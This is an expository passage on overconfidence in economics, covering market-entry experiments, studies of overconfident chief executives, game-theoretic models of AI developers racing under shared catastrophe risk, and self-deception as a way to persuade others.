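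Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, compared the two kinds of contest. In their first experiment, 160 people in blocks of 40 took an easy quiz and a hard quiz, then chose which one to compete on. Each competition was a lottery for one prize, in which higher-ranked entrants held more tickets. One prize was $90 and the other $45, so for the two contests to pay equally well on average, two thirds of the participants had to enter the one with the larger prize.

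| Prizes | Should have chosen the easy quiz | Chose the easy quiz | Easy entrants' expected winnings | Hard entrants' expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 for easy, $45 for hard | 67% | 70% | $3.21 | $3.75 |
| $45 for easy, $90 for hard | 33% | 64% | $1.76 | $6.21 |

Entry was close to the right level when the easy quiz had the larger prize, and nearly twice the right level when it had the smaller one. Of the 107 people who chose the easy quiz, 74 would have done better on the hard one, while 11 of the 53 who chose the hard quiz would have done better by switching. But the experimenters always paid out both prizes, so the crowding only moved money from one set of entrants to the other. In Camerer and Lovallo's market, by contrast, each entrant beyond capacity cost the group $10.

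Participants crowded into the easy quiz even though they underestimated their scores on it. On average they got seven of the ten easy questions right and thought they had got six. On the hard quiz they got fewer than four right and thought they had got between four and five. How they thought they compared with others predicted which quiz they chose.

A second experiment let people stay out of both contests and take a 10% chance of $15. Only 15% took it, while 64% still chose the easy quiz and 21% the hard one. To check whether people had forgotten about the competition, the experiment had half of them first estimate everyone's scores and choices. This made no difference, with 65% of them choosing the easy quiz. In the first experiment, too, people had correctly expected the easy quiz to be more crowded. Cain and colleagues conclude that people do think about their competitors but wrongly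 expect to beat them. This fits Camerer and Lovallo's forecasts better than it fits *What Competition?*, which describes founders as inattentive to their rivals.

The same experiment helps explain how entrepreneurs stay confident in difficult industries. People who chose the hard quiz thought they had scored 5.3 and others had scored 5.1. They had actually scored 2.3, and the average was 1.9, so they greatly overestimated the scores but were right to think they were better than most. People who stayed out had scored 1.2. Most people underrate themselves at a hard task and stay out, and the few who enter are those who think they are good at it, sometimes correctly.

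Real industries show a similar pattern, though the evidence is rougher. Cain and colleagues asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon University how well they understood what it takes to succeed in various industries, 118 in all. Industries that people felt more confident about had higher rates of new firms in American business records from the 1980s and 1990s, even after allowing for perceived barriers to entry. But the question didn't separate confidence in running such a business from confidence in beating others at it. People may also start firms in familiar industries for good reasons, such as having worked in them.

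### Rational people can look overconfident

Economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra argued in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that much of the evidence for overplacement does not show it. Most people can rate themselves above average without anyone having made a mistake.

Suppose half of all drivers are skilled and never crash, while each of the others has a 40% chance of crashing in the first year. Nobody knows at the start which kind of driver they are. After a year, 80% of drivers haven't crashed, and each of them should put their chance of being skilled at 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If a researcher asks drivers whether they are in the better half, 80% will correctly reason that they probably are.

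Correct reasoning does limit the average of these beliefs. The 80% who say 62.5% and the 20% who say zero average exactly 50%, the true share of skilled drivers. To detect an average above the true share, researchers have to ask people for probabilities, not just whether they think they are above average. In the Amsterdam experiment, people who had nothing to gain from exaggerating put their chance of being in the top half of their group at about 63% on average. Charness and colleagues cite Benoît and Dubra and treat this figure as inconclusive. It is still hard to reconcile with correct reasoning, unless the participants began with a mistaken idea of how good the others would be.

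Behaviour with money at stake is harder to explain without overconfidence than self-ratings are. The drivers in the example could rationally bet on their own skill at fair odds, and as a group they would break even. Camerer and Lovallo's self-selected entrants, however, lost money in most skill rounds. Bad luck or a miscount of rivals might explain a few losing rounds, but well-calibrated entrants wouldn't lose so regularly.

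The objection has more force against the experiments with easy and hard quizzes, where people can misjudge how they rank because they know less about others than about themselves. Someone may choose to compete on a quiz because they find it easy, and face a crowd of rivals, without having reasoned badly. Moore and Small (2007) find that the effect weakens when people learn how others did, but grows when they learn only how they did themselves. Telling founders more about their own performance could therefore make overcrowding worse. But reasonable ignorance doesn't explain why doubling a prize that everyone could see had so little effect on entry.

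### Each hopes to deter, and all arrive

Confidence can keep rivals out only when some competitors are more confident than others, so it can also lead too many competitors to enter.

In Gannon and Zhang's game, a realist gives way to a player who will always fight, and the same can happen when firms decide whether to enter a market. Suppose two equally able firms can each spend 6 to enter a market that is worth 10 to the winner. If one firm thinks it would win 70% of the time, it always enters. A realistic rival who recognises this stays out, and the overconfident firm gains 4. If both firms think they would win 70% of the time, both enter expecting to gain 1, and each loses 1 on average.

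Most of the receivers' decisions in Amsterdam fit a similar logic, which was to enter if they were at least as confident as the sender. Under that rule, adding 10 points to both people's confidence doesn't change the receiver's decision. Male senders claimed 73% and male receivers 76%, so if the receivers meant what they wrote, exaggerating gave the senders little advantage over other men.

Timing also matters. A receiver saw the sender's claim before deciding, whereas Camerer and Lovallo's participants all decided at once. If they had been able to boast, the boasts might have kept some of them out, or everyone might have boasted equally and entered anyway. Like those participants, founders often decide without knowing who else is entering. They may spend a year preparing before anyone can see that they have entered, and by then their rivals have spent money too.

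Deterring rivals can keep people from learning that they are overconfident. *Strategic Competition and Self-Confidence* (2024), by Stefanie Brilon, Simona Grassi, Manuel Grieder and Jonathan Schulz, compares a setting in which players could scare off competitors by overstating their ability with one in which they had no reason to overstate it. Overconfidence persisted in the first setting but vanished in the second. Players who won because nobody challenged them raised their opinion of themselves as if they had beaten someone, while players who hadn't competed tended not to revise theirs.

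Exaggerated claims also made the people who heard them more confident in their own ability, according to *Competition and Confidence*, FernUni Schweiz's summary of the same project. A boast that keeps a rival out of one market may therefore make him more willing to enter the next. The boaster will probably enter that market too, because she won the first one unopposed and believes she earned the win.

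## How companies fare under overconfident chief executives

In a laboratory, researchers can compare people's opinions of their own ability with their scores. They can't do this with the heads of large companies, so they infer chief executives' confidence from what they do with their own money, how journalists describe them, or what they forecast. They then compare companies run by overconfident chief executives with other companies.

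### Inferring confidence from stock options

Companies pay chief executives partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, usually the price on the day of the grant. If the fixed price is $10 and the shares now trade at $25, an executive who exercises an option, buying a share for $10, can sell it and make $15. Options typically last ten years, and executives can exercise all of them after about four. An executive can't sell her options or insure herself against a fall in the share price, and her career already depends on the company. Once the price has risen far enough, she should therefore exercise the options, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere.

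Some executives hold on to their stock options even when they have reason to exercise them. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) treat this as a sign that these executives overestimate how well the company will do under their leadership. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) refine the options measures and add one based on press coverage.

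| Measure | Who counts as overconfident | What else it could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Holder 67 | Keeps an option with five years left, although the shares are at least 67% above its price | Inside information, a taste for risk, delaying tax |
| Longholder | Keeps an option into its final year and until it expires, although the shares are at least 40% above its price | The same, or inertia |
| Net Buyer | Adds to her shares in the company in more years than she reduces them, over her first five years in the data | Inside information, reassuring investors |
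| Press | Newspapers call her confident or optimistic more often than cautious, steady or practical | A confident manner, good recent results |
| Forecasts | Predicts higher profits than the company goes on to earn | Supporting the share price |

Inside information doesn't seem to explain why executives kept their options, because on average they didn't profit from waiting. Malmendier and Tate found that the average Holder 67 executive would have done about as well by exercising earlier and buying a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. These executives beat the index only 46% of the time. Inertia is also an unlikely explanation, because 68% of Longholders made other trades in their own holdings in the two years before the option's final year. A taste for risk is harder to rule out, though Malmendier and Tate argue that it wouldn't explain why these executives avoid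 issuing new shares.

The measures are also only weakly correlated. In the 2004 paper, the correlation is 0.25 between Longholder and Holder 67, and 0.06 between Holder 67 and Net Buyer.

*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) compared the options measure with detailed assessments of executives' personalities. Longholders had several traits that researchers associate with overconfidence, but they also had lower general ability. The same was true of executives whom the forecast measure classed as overconfident. Lower ability, as well as overconfidence, may therefore contribute when a Longholder's company does badly. It also makes talent a less likely explanation for a Longholder's successes.

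The options measure mainly detects overestimation and is little help in judging whether an executive thinks she is better than her rivals. Malmendier and Tate add that it would not detect overprecision, since an executive who thinks she can predict the share price closely has less reason to delay exercising her options.

### Investment and takeovers

In Malmendier and Tate's model, when a chief executive overestimates returns, how much she invests depends on how much cash the company has. Suppose an investment returns 20 times the square root of the amount invested. The best amount is 100, because each unit beyond that returns less than it costs. An executive who overestimates returns by 20% wants to invest 144, although the last 44 units return only 40. If the company has only 50 in cash and can't borrow, she has to sell new shares to invest more than that. She thinks investors undervalue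 her plans, so the price they offer seems too low, and she settles for investing somewhere between 100 and 144. A realist would invest 100 whether or not the company had to sell shares.

In data on 477 large US companies from 1980 to 1994, each extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 23 cents more investment under a Holder 67 executive than under others. On the Longholder measure, the difference was significant only in the fifth of companies that depended most on selling shares, where it was about 50 cents. Kaplan and colleagues found that the link between late exercise and investment remained after they controlled for ability. This is good evidence that the belief changes behaviour, but not that it helps the company.

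Overconfidence seems to hurt companies in takeovers. In a sample of 394 companies over the same years, Malmendier and Tate found that Longholders made at least one acquisition in 16% of their years in charge, compared with 11% for other chief executives. In the three days around a bid's announcement, the acquirer's shares fell by 0.90% relative to the market if a Longholder ran the company and by 0.12% if someone else did. With controls for the type of deal and other differences, the gap was about 1.1 percentage points.

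The fall in share price was larger, at 1.6%, for executives who had already kept an option until it expired. Malmendier and Tate suggest that investors may discount an executive's bids once her trades have revealed her overconfidence. If so, being seen as overconfident costs her company money when she bids for another. But a three-day price change reflects investors' expectations of a takeover, which can be wrong.

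### Patents and research

Overconfident executives look better on innovation. Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, applied the Holder 67 measure to 290 large companies that file patents. They found that the arrival of an overconfident chief executive was associated with a 25% to 35% increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them. Part of the increase came from spending about 17% more on research, but companies with overconfident chief executives also obtained 28% more citation-weighted patents than other companies with the same past research spending.

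Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, also found more patents and citations under overconfident chief executives between 1993 and 2003, though only in innovative industries. They suggest that managers are usually too cautious for their shareholders' good, so overconfidence brings them closer to the right level of risk. This benefit doesn't depend on rivals reacting. In takeovers, however, the same executives may overestimate how large a company they can control.

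### Competition and what rivals do

In the models where owners hire biased managers, the owners gain because rivals back off. Galasso and Simcoe tested whether the link between overconfidence and patents is stronger in competitive industries, which they identified by low profit margins. Their estimates imply that in an industry with a 5% margin, a company with an overconfident chief executive gets about 67% more citation-weighted patents for the same past research spending. It gets 26% more at an 11% margin, the sample average, and no more at a 16% margin.

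Galasso and Simcoe measured patents at the executive's own company, so their result doesn't show that rivals retreat. They explain it with a model in which a chief executive innovates to prove her talent. An overconfident one thinks that the market underrates her and that she will probably succeed. Suppose the market thinks there is a 50% chance that she is talented. If untalented executives succeed a quarter as often as talented ones, a success raises this estimate to 80%. If they succeed four fifths as often, it rises only to 56%. Galasso and Simcoe assume that competition makes success harder for untalented executives in particular, so success is stronger evidence of talent in a competitive industry. They also show that if competition instead lowered everyone's chances by the same proportion, overconfidence would matter less where competition is strong.

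The effect of competition also depends on how Galasso and Simcoe define overconfidence. In a larger sample of 1,491 innovating companies from 1992 to 2001, overconfidence was still linked to patents, but the effect of competition appeared only when they counted executives as overconfident if their unexercised options were among the top 10% relative to their pay.

Low margins are a poor test of the commitment theory because a company with low margins often has many rivals and little influence over any of them. *CEO Overconfidence and overinvestment under product market competition* presents a model in which companies choose how much to produce after hiring a chief executive to run research and production. As competition intensifies in the model, companies hire more overconfident chief executives at first, then less overconfident ones.

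There is little direct evidence on how rivals respond. Research from National Cheng Kung University on 165 paired companies in 12 industries found that a company loses value when managerial overconfidence contributes to a price war. This fits the earlier price game, in which a manager who underestimated her costs lowered both firms' profits.

Overconfident executives may also compete less. Giebel, Marvão and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Overconfidence and Collusion*, studied 2,987 US companies, 76 of which were convicted members of cartels (illegal agreements not to compete). Companies with overconfident chief executives were more likely to be among the 76. Cartels that involved such executives also had up to a 37% lower risk of breaking up at any given time.

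In Giebel and colleagues' model, managers overestimate how well they can hide a cartel, and so underestimate the risk of getting caught. Suppose joining adds 4 million a year to profits, the fine is 30 million, and the real chance of getting caught is 15% a year. The expected fine is 4.5 million a year, more than the added profit. A manager who thinks she has cut the chance to 10% expects to pay only 3 million, so she joins. In the model, such managers may also hide their tracks less carefully because they feel safe, which makes them more likely to be caught than realistic managers.

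Because the data contain only cartels that the authorities caught, it is unclear whether overconfident executives join more cartels or get caught more often. Giebel and colleagues had no direct measure of what managers believed about detection. They inferred overconfidence from late option exercise and assumed that someone who overrates her ability to raise the share price also overrates her ability to hide a cartel.

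### Which companies hire them, and which failures go missing

A company that already plans to take more risks may look for a bold chief executive, and its patents would then rise after she arrives even if her beliefs made no difference. Hirshleifer and colleagues still found a link between overconfidence and innovation after excluding executives who had been at their companies only briefly, and they take this as evidence that selective hiring isn't the main explanation.

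Galasso and Simcoe studied 28 companies that appointed an overconfident chief executive, including Intel, which Andrew Grove took over in 1987. Citation-weighted patents rose by 55% more at these companies than at those that appointed someone else, with no clear trend beforehand. Permanent differences between companies can't explain this result, but it could reflect a board's decision to change direction and hire a chief executive to suit. Patents rose sharply in the year of the appointment, and since research usually takes years, some of the early increase may have come from work already under way. The link was stronger where the chief executive was also chairman and president, which would make sense if the chief executive's own beliefs were driving the change.

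The omission of failed companies is a more serious problem. An executive can count as Holder 67 only if her company's share price rises by at least 67% and she stays long enough to keep an option she could have exercised. Galasso and Simcoe could classify only 304 of their 627 chief executives. Both their sample and Malmendier and Tate's include only companies that appeared at least four times on *Forbes* magazine's lists of the largest US companies. An overconfident executive who ruined her company in her third year would be missing.

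The realists in these studies had to meet the same conditions, so the comparison is unfair only if overconfident executives fail more often, which they might. In a 2010 draft, Hirshleifer and colleagues reported that companies run by overconfident executives had more volatile share returns, so some of the survivors' success may be due to the lottery effect. Kowalzick (2023), in *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits*, argues that overconfident chief executives misread a severe decline in their companies, which makes recovery less likely, and predicts that replacing them would help failing companies.

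### Gains and losses for owners, executives and the public

The effect on owners' earnings is less clear than the effect on patents. The same 2010 draft found no link between overconfidence and lower sales, return on assets, or market value relative to assets. The published study found that overconfident chief executives were better at turning growth opportunities into company value, especially in innovative industries. *CEO confidence and stock returns (2016)* reports higher share returns under overconfident chief executives in both innovative and other industries. Guo, Huang and Lu find higher market value and better operating performance at companies with more overconfident directors.

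These results make it unlikely that overconfident chief executives are generally bad for surviving companies. They don't show that a company would have earned less if the same chief executive had judged her prospects correctly, which is the comparison that matters for the theory. Higher share returns may also be partly a reward for bearing more risk.

The executives seem to gain little from their overconfidence, at least as investors. On average, they earned nothing extra by keeping their stock options, and doing so left far more of their wealth in a single company. They may gain in other ways, such as earning higher pay or staying in the job longer.

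More patents are probably good for the public, because other companies can learn from them. Galasso and Simcoe also find that overconfident executives' companies draw on a wider range of earlier inventions. However, Kraft, Dickler and Withers (2023), in *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?*, note that researchers know less about whether these executives produce breakthroughs than about their effect on innovation in general. Takeovers may harm the public less than the buyer's shareholders, since some of what the buyer loses by overpaying goes to the target's shareholders. Cartels are worse for the public than for their members, because customers pay higher prices for as long as the agreement lasts.

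## Low estimates of catastrophe risk in a race between developers

When an overconfident chief executive overpays for a takeover, her own shareholders bear most of the loss. But an AI catastrophe could ruin every developer, including those that took more care, so a developer who underestimates the risk misjudges a danger that her rivals share.

Racing faster costs a developer money and raises the chance of a catastrophe. If she underestimates that chance, her mistake is like underestimating the cost of effort in a contest, rather than overrating her own skill. In the simple two-player contest, underestimating the cost of effort makes a player work harder and win more often, while overrating her skill makes her ease off.

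Santos-Pinto and Sekeris doubt that competitors often misjudge their own cost of effort. This doubt applies less to catastrophe risk, because developers can't check their estimates of it against bills, as they can with expenses, and experts disagree about how large it is.

### Two developers and a shared hazard

Suppose two developers race for a prize of 100. Each unit of effort costs the developer who exerts it 0.5 in money and adds 0.5 to each developer's expected losses from catastrophe. A developer who judges the risk correctly counts a total of 1 per unit, so two such developers exert 25 units each. A developer who thinks the risk is zero counts only the 0.5 in money. In the table, each developer knows what the other believes.

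| Beliefs | Efforts | First developer wins | First developer earns | Second developer earns | Catastrophe losses for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 25 and 25 | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| First thinks the hazard is zero | 44.4 and 22.2 | 67% | 11.1 | −11.1 | 33.3 |
| Both think it is zero | 50 and 50 | 50% | −25 | −25 | 50 |

A lone optimist wins two times in three and raises the total hazard by a third. She earns a little less than she would have with a correct belief, but her rival loses far more. If the winner goes on to lead the industry, optimists will tend to end up in charge even though optimism lowers their own earnings. The rival has no reason to copy her, since doing so would lower his payoff from −11.1 to −25. If he doesn't know about her optimism and keeps exerting 25 units of effort, she earns only 6.4.

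A developer who starts with an advantage can profit from underestimating the hazard. If the first developer's effort costs her only 0.25 per unit in money, she earns 20.4 when she judges the hazard correctly and 24 when she thinks it is zero, while her rival's earnings fall from 2 to −28. She gains partly because he cuts his effort, which also reduces the catastrophe losses he imposes on her. If each developer's catastrophe losses came only from its own effort, the same belief would lower her earnings from 32.7 to 32. Ignoring the shared hazard would also lower the earnings of a developer at a disadvantage, whose effort costs 0.75 per unit in money, from 7.4 to 4.1.

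The race is inefficient even when both developers have correct beliefs, because each ignores that every unit of her effort lowers the other's payoff by 0.5. If both took this into account, each would exert 16.7 units of effort and earn 25 instead of 12.5.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by skipping precautions. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and its only choice is a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

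Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth es more to it than a rival's success. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. These effects balance when the safety level s is μ/(en), or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, both choose full safety. Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or both know everything.

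The teams in this model agree on the danger. Suppose instead that one of two teams with an enmity of 1 thinks that skipping precautions is half as dangerous as it really is, and the other team knows this. In the new solution, the optimistic team chooses a safety level of 0.06 and its rival chooses 0.35. The optimistic team wins 75% of the time, but the chance of disaster is now 87%. The optimistic team's true payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.05, less than its rival's 0.09, because most of its victories end in disaster.

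The rival also cuts safety in response, because skipping precautions does a team no harm if it loses, and the rival now expects to lose. In the contest with a shared hazard, the rival slowed down instead.

An optimistic team can also raise the risk of disaster without winning. When teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger team wins, but it can't be so careful that the weaker one would overtake it by skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues show that the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. A lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 therefore give a safety level of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster. If the weaker team thinks the danger is half what it is, it would give up all its precautions to get ahead, so the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.3 to keep winning. The chance of disaster then rises to 70%.

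### When developers disagree about the risk

Most later race models still assume that everyone agrees on the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) is an exception. It models two rivals deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task people can. If the system is safe, the first to deploy takes the whole prize. If it isn't, both rivals suffer the same loss, D.

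Tan first assumes that both rivals' systems are equally safe. A developer suffers the same loss from a catastrophe, D, whether she or her rival caused it, so D does not affect her choice between going first and going second. Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and D is 100. Going first beats going second once the prize exceeds 10/0.8, or 12.5, but deployment is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If both developers wrongly put the chance of safety at 90%, the lower threshold falls only to 11.1, because D never affected it.

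This result assumes that a developer's rival will deploy immediately if she holds back. If holding back instead gave both of them more time for safety research, the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

Tan then lets each developer believe that its own system is safer. If a developer puts her own chance of safety at 80% and her rival's at 75%, going first also reduces her expected loss by 5, and she deploys once the prize exceeds 6.25. If D, the damage from a catastrophe, is 200 instead of 100, she deploys for any positive prize. A developer who believes her system is safer therefore deploys for a smaller prize when she expects a catastrophe to do more damage. If she is wrong about being safer, her error is overplacement, which she can make even if she thinks the overall risk is high.

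A low estimate of catastrophe risk is not a requirement for joining the race between AI developers, and some leaders seem to have joined without one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. It also notes that Elon Musk has explained his participation by saying the race would happen without him.

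When developers disagree about risk, the most optimistic one can also take the lead even if optimism brings no advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome. If five developers independently assess a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will deploy it. The first to deploy will have underestimated the risk, even if most of the developers judged it correctly.

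### Rivals who answer speed with speed

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The same reasoning applies to two companies. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and a side that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of being first. If either side accelerates, the risk of catastrophe lowers each side's expected payoff by 30. When both know this, neither gains by accelerating alone, because its expected payoff would be 46, compared with 60 if neither accelerates and each has an even chance of being first.

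If one side thinks the loss from catastrophe is only 10, it expects 66 from accelerating, so it accelerates. The other side still knows that the loss is 30, but it now faces that loss whether or not it accelerates, so it accelerates too. Both end up with 30 instead of 60, and the optimistic side's chance of being first is still 50%.

An optimistic developer does better if a worried rival would rather stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a case called Subversion, in which the frontrunner fears catastrophe enough to pause while the laggard races to overtake it. In the model, the frontrunner can still win after pausing, so its caution makes a catastrophe less likely. In this case, a laggard that underestimates the cost of losing control could gain a chance of winning by racing when a realist would not.

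Which response is more likely depends partly on how much a developer has to lose. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe destroys everything the AI companies would have earned. When one company speeds up, its rivals become less likely to win the prize, so they have less to protect and may take more risk. Gan's formula implies that if one of two evenly matched companies changes its speed slightly, the other always changes its own in the same direction. With three companies, this happens only if the prize is more than three times what each company keeps without winning.

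Where rivals match each other's speed, a firm could profit from overestimating the danger rather than underestimating it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that when a firm in this model credibly commits to caution, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A visible and stubborn fear of catastrophe might serve as such a commitment, much as a bias towards higher prices did in the price game.

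In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a rival's unsafe choice in one round strongly predicted a player's own unsafe choice in the next, which is some evidence that competitors match a rival's risk-taking.

### How much difference a low estimate makes

An error about risk matters most when it changes a developer's choice between restraint and racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates the level of risk at which that choice changes in a simple two-sided race. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side prefers to pause, provided the other does too, once the chance of doom exceeds 10%. The threshold rises to 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good. With the 10% threshold, estimating the risk at 5% when it is really 15% would wreck an agreement to pause, but estimating it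 at 25% when it is really 60% would make no difference.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find similar thresholds in a race that unfolds over time. Their two firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, which improves at a steady rate. When the hazard is low, the firms race, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either racing or restraint can last. Suppose profits grow 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both keep pace with safety knowledge. Racing forever is better for them only if the hazard is below 5% a year. If the hazard is actually 8% but both firms estimate it at 3%, they would race even though both would be better off keeping pace with safety knowledge.

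Optimism makes less difference where competition is already intense. In Gan's main example, three companies know the risk and put half their computing power into making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan's formulas imply that if all three underestimated the hazard by a quarter, they would raise this share of computing power to the maximum of 95%, which would shorten the period to 14.6 months and raise the chance of catastrophe to 81%. A common speed limit chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff would cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%, but if only one company observed that limit, it would still be 57%. The scenario is illustrative, and Gan also considers a version in which the race carries a 25% risk.

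### Accidents that hurt the careless, and safety that helps the product

Optimism lowers a developer's earnings more when the harm falls on whoever causes it. In the two-developer example, suppose each unit of effort adds 1 to the expected accident losses of the developer who exerts it and nothing to the other's. The total harm per unit is the same as before, but two realists now exert only 16.7 units each and earn 25. A developer who thinks the accident losses are zero would exert 37.5 units against her rival's 12.5. She would win three times in four but earn only 18.75.

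Customers could impose such losses by leaving after an accident, and governments could do so through liability. Tan finds that liability of twice D would close the suicide region, and argues that it could deter developers in advance even though nobody could enforce it after an existential catastrophe. But a developer responds to the penalty multiplied by the chance she assigns to an accident, so no penalty will slow her down if she thinks that chance is zero. A charge on speed itself would still slow her down, because it is due whether or not anything goes wrong. In the original example, a charge of 0.5 per unit of effort would bring two optimists from 50 units each back to 25.

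Rivals can also learn from an early mover's accidents. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may delay entry to learn from others' experiments, but that a large first-mover advantage can make them deploy too early. When waiting is the better choice, an optimist who deploys first bears the cost of experiments that help everyone else.

Safety work may also make the product better. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a commenter suggests that teams will need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. Suppose this benefit offsets half of the speed lost to precautions. The two teams with an enmity of 1 that chose a safety level of 0.5 would then choose full safety. A team that thought the danger was half its real size would still skip precautions unless the benefit offset at least three quarters of the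 lost speed. If precautions improved the product enough to raise a team's score, an optimist who skipped them would have a slower and more dangerous project.

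## Self-deception as a way to persuade investors, recruits and regulators

A low estimate of catastrophe risk changes how fast an AI developer races, and it may also help her persuade the investors, recruits and officials whose support her company needs. A leader who tells them that a catastrophe is unlikely may be more convincing if she believes it.

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that self-deception could evolve because it helps animals deceive others. When animals deceive one another, selection favours those that can spot deceit. It may then also favour deceivers that hide the truth from themselves, because they can't give it away. Von Hippel and Trivers developed this idea into a full theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They argue that people who believe their own false claims don't show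 the usual signs of lying, avoid the mental effort of lying, and are punished less if found out. They also argue that self-deception lets people show more confidence than the facts warrant, which has social advantages of its own.

### Whether sincerity helps a false claim

The theory assumes that audiences are good at telling when someone is lying. Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, objects that the available research contradicts this. In a 2006 review, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people judged 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies.

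If a self-deceived speaker comes across like someone telling the truth, she is therefore about 8 percentage points more likely to be believed than a liar is. For a founder asking for $10 million, that difference is worth $800,000 on average, and a serious misjudgement of her own business could easily cost more. But the research mostly involved strangers and lies with little at stake. An investor who has known the founder for years may be better at spotting a deliberate lie, which would make sincerity more valuable.

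Lying may also take effort, because a liar has to keep in mind both what she knows and what she claims. Dunning (2011), in *Get thee to a laboratory*, suggests that people can avoid this effort without deceiving themselves, by not caring about the truth. A founder who never asks herself whether her safety claims are true has no conflicting belief to suppress. She also avoids the harm a false belief could do, since she can still look into the matter when a decision depends on it.

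It is also unclear how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that conscious memories and attitudes can differ from unconscious ones. But if the founder still holds an accurate belief unconsciously, keeping it out of her conscious mind may take effort too. If she no longer holds it, she can't use it when she needs it.

The argument about punishment is easier to accept, since people tend to forgive honest mistakes more readily than lies. Suppose a false claim gains a speaker $10,000, and exposure costs a liar $25,000 but an honestly mistaken speaker only $12,500. On average, the lie is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 40%, while the mistake is profitable up to 80%. Without this leniency, bluffing may be the better strategy. In the model by Li and colleagues, bluffing settled at a higher level than overconfidence because its benefit is immediate.

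McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, suggest that people may also deceive themselves because they want to see themselves as moral. Deceiving others without guilt would then be a side benefit, and the attempt to convince oneself may not succeed. Humphrey (2011), in *It takes a thief to catch a thief*, adds that people who don't notice their own deceit probably become worse at noticing other people's. A founder who has convinced herself of her safety claims might be slow to see that one of her engineering teams has done the same.

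An audience that knows about self-deception should discount even sincere confidence. Suppose half of all founders have a sound product and are rightly confident in it. If one in five of the others deceives herself into the same confidence, 83% of confident founders have a sound product. If all the others do, the share falls to 50%, the same as among all founders, and investors can learn nothing about the product from a founder's confidence. Self-deception therefore persuades best when it is rare, or when audiences underestimate how common it is.

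### Experiments on persuading others of one's own ability

Dunning called for laboratory tests of the theory, and several followed. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) compare their results with earlier work, including an experiment two of them ran in Munich. The 288 participants took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, in short face-to-face interviews, that they had finished in the top two of their group. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of having finished in the top two, and the experimenters paid for accurate estimates.

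The people who expected to persuade someone put their chance at 62% on average, compared with 58% for the others. This difference was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out one very pessimistic participant. But a repeat with 400 new people found a similar gap, 61% compared with 54%.

Each interviewee then saw a coloured ball that gave an imperfect hint of their result, as in the bargaining experiment described earlier. They told the interviewers, in a single sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. A favourable ball raised the interviewers' estimates by nearly 6 points, even though the interviewers also earned money for accuracy. Interviewees' private confidence still affected these estimates after the researchers controlled for the number each person stated, so manner seems to have mattered as well as words.

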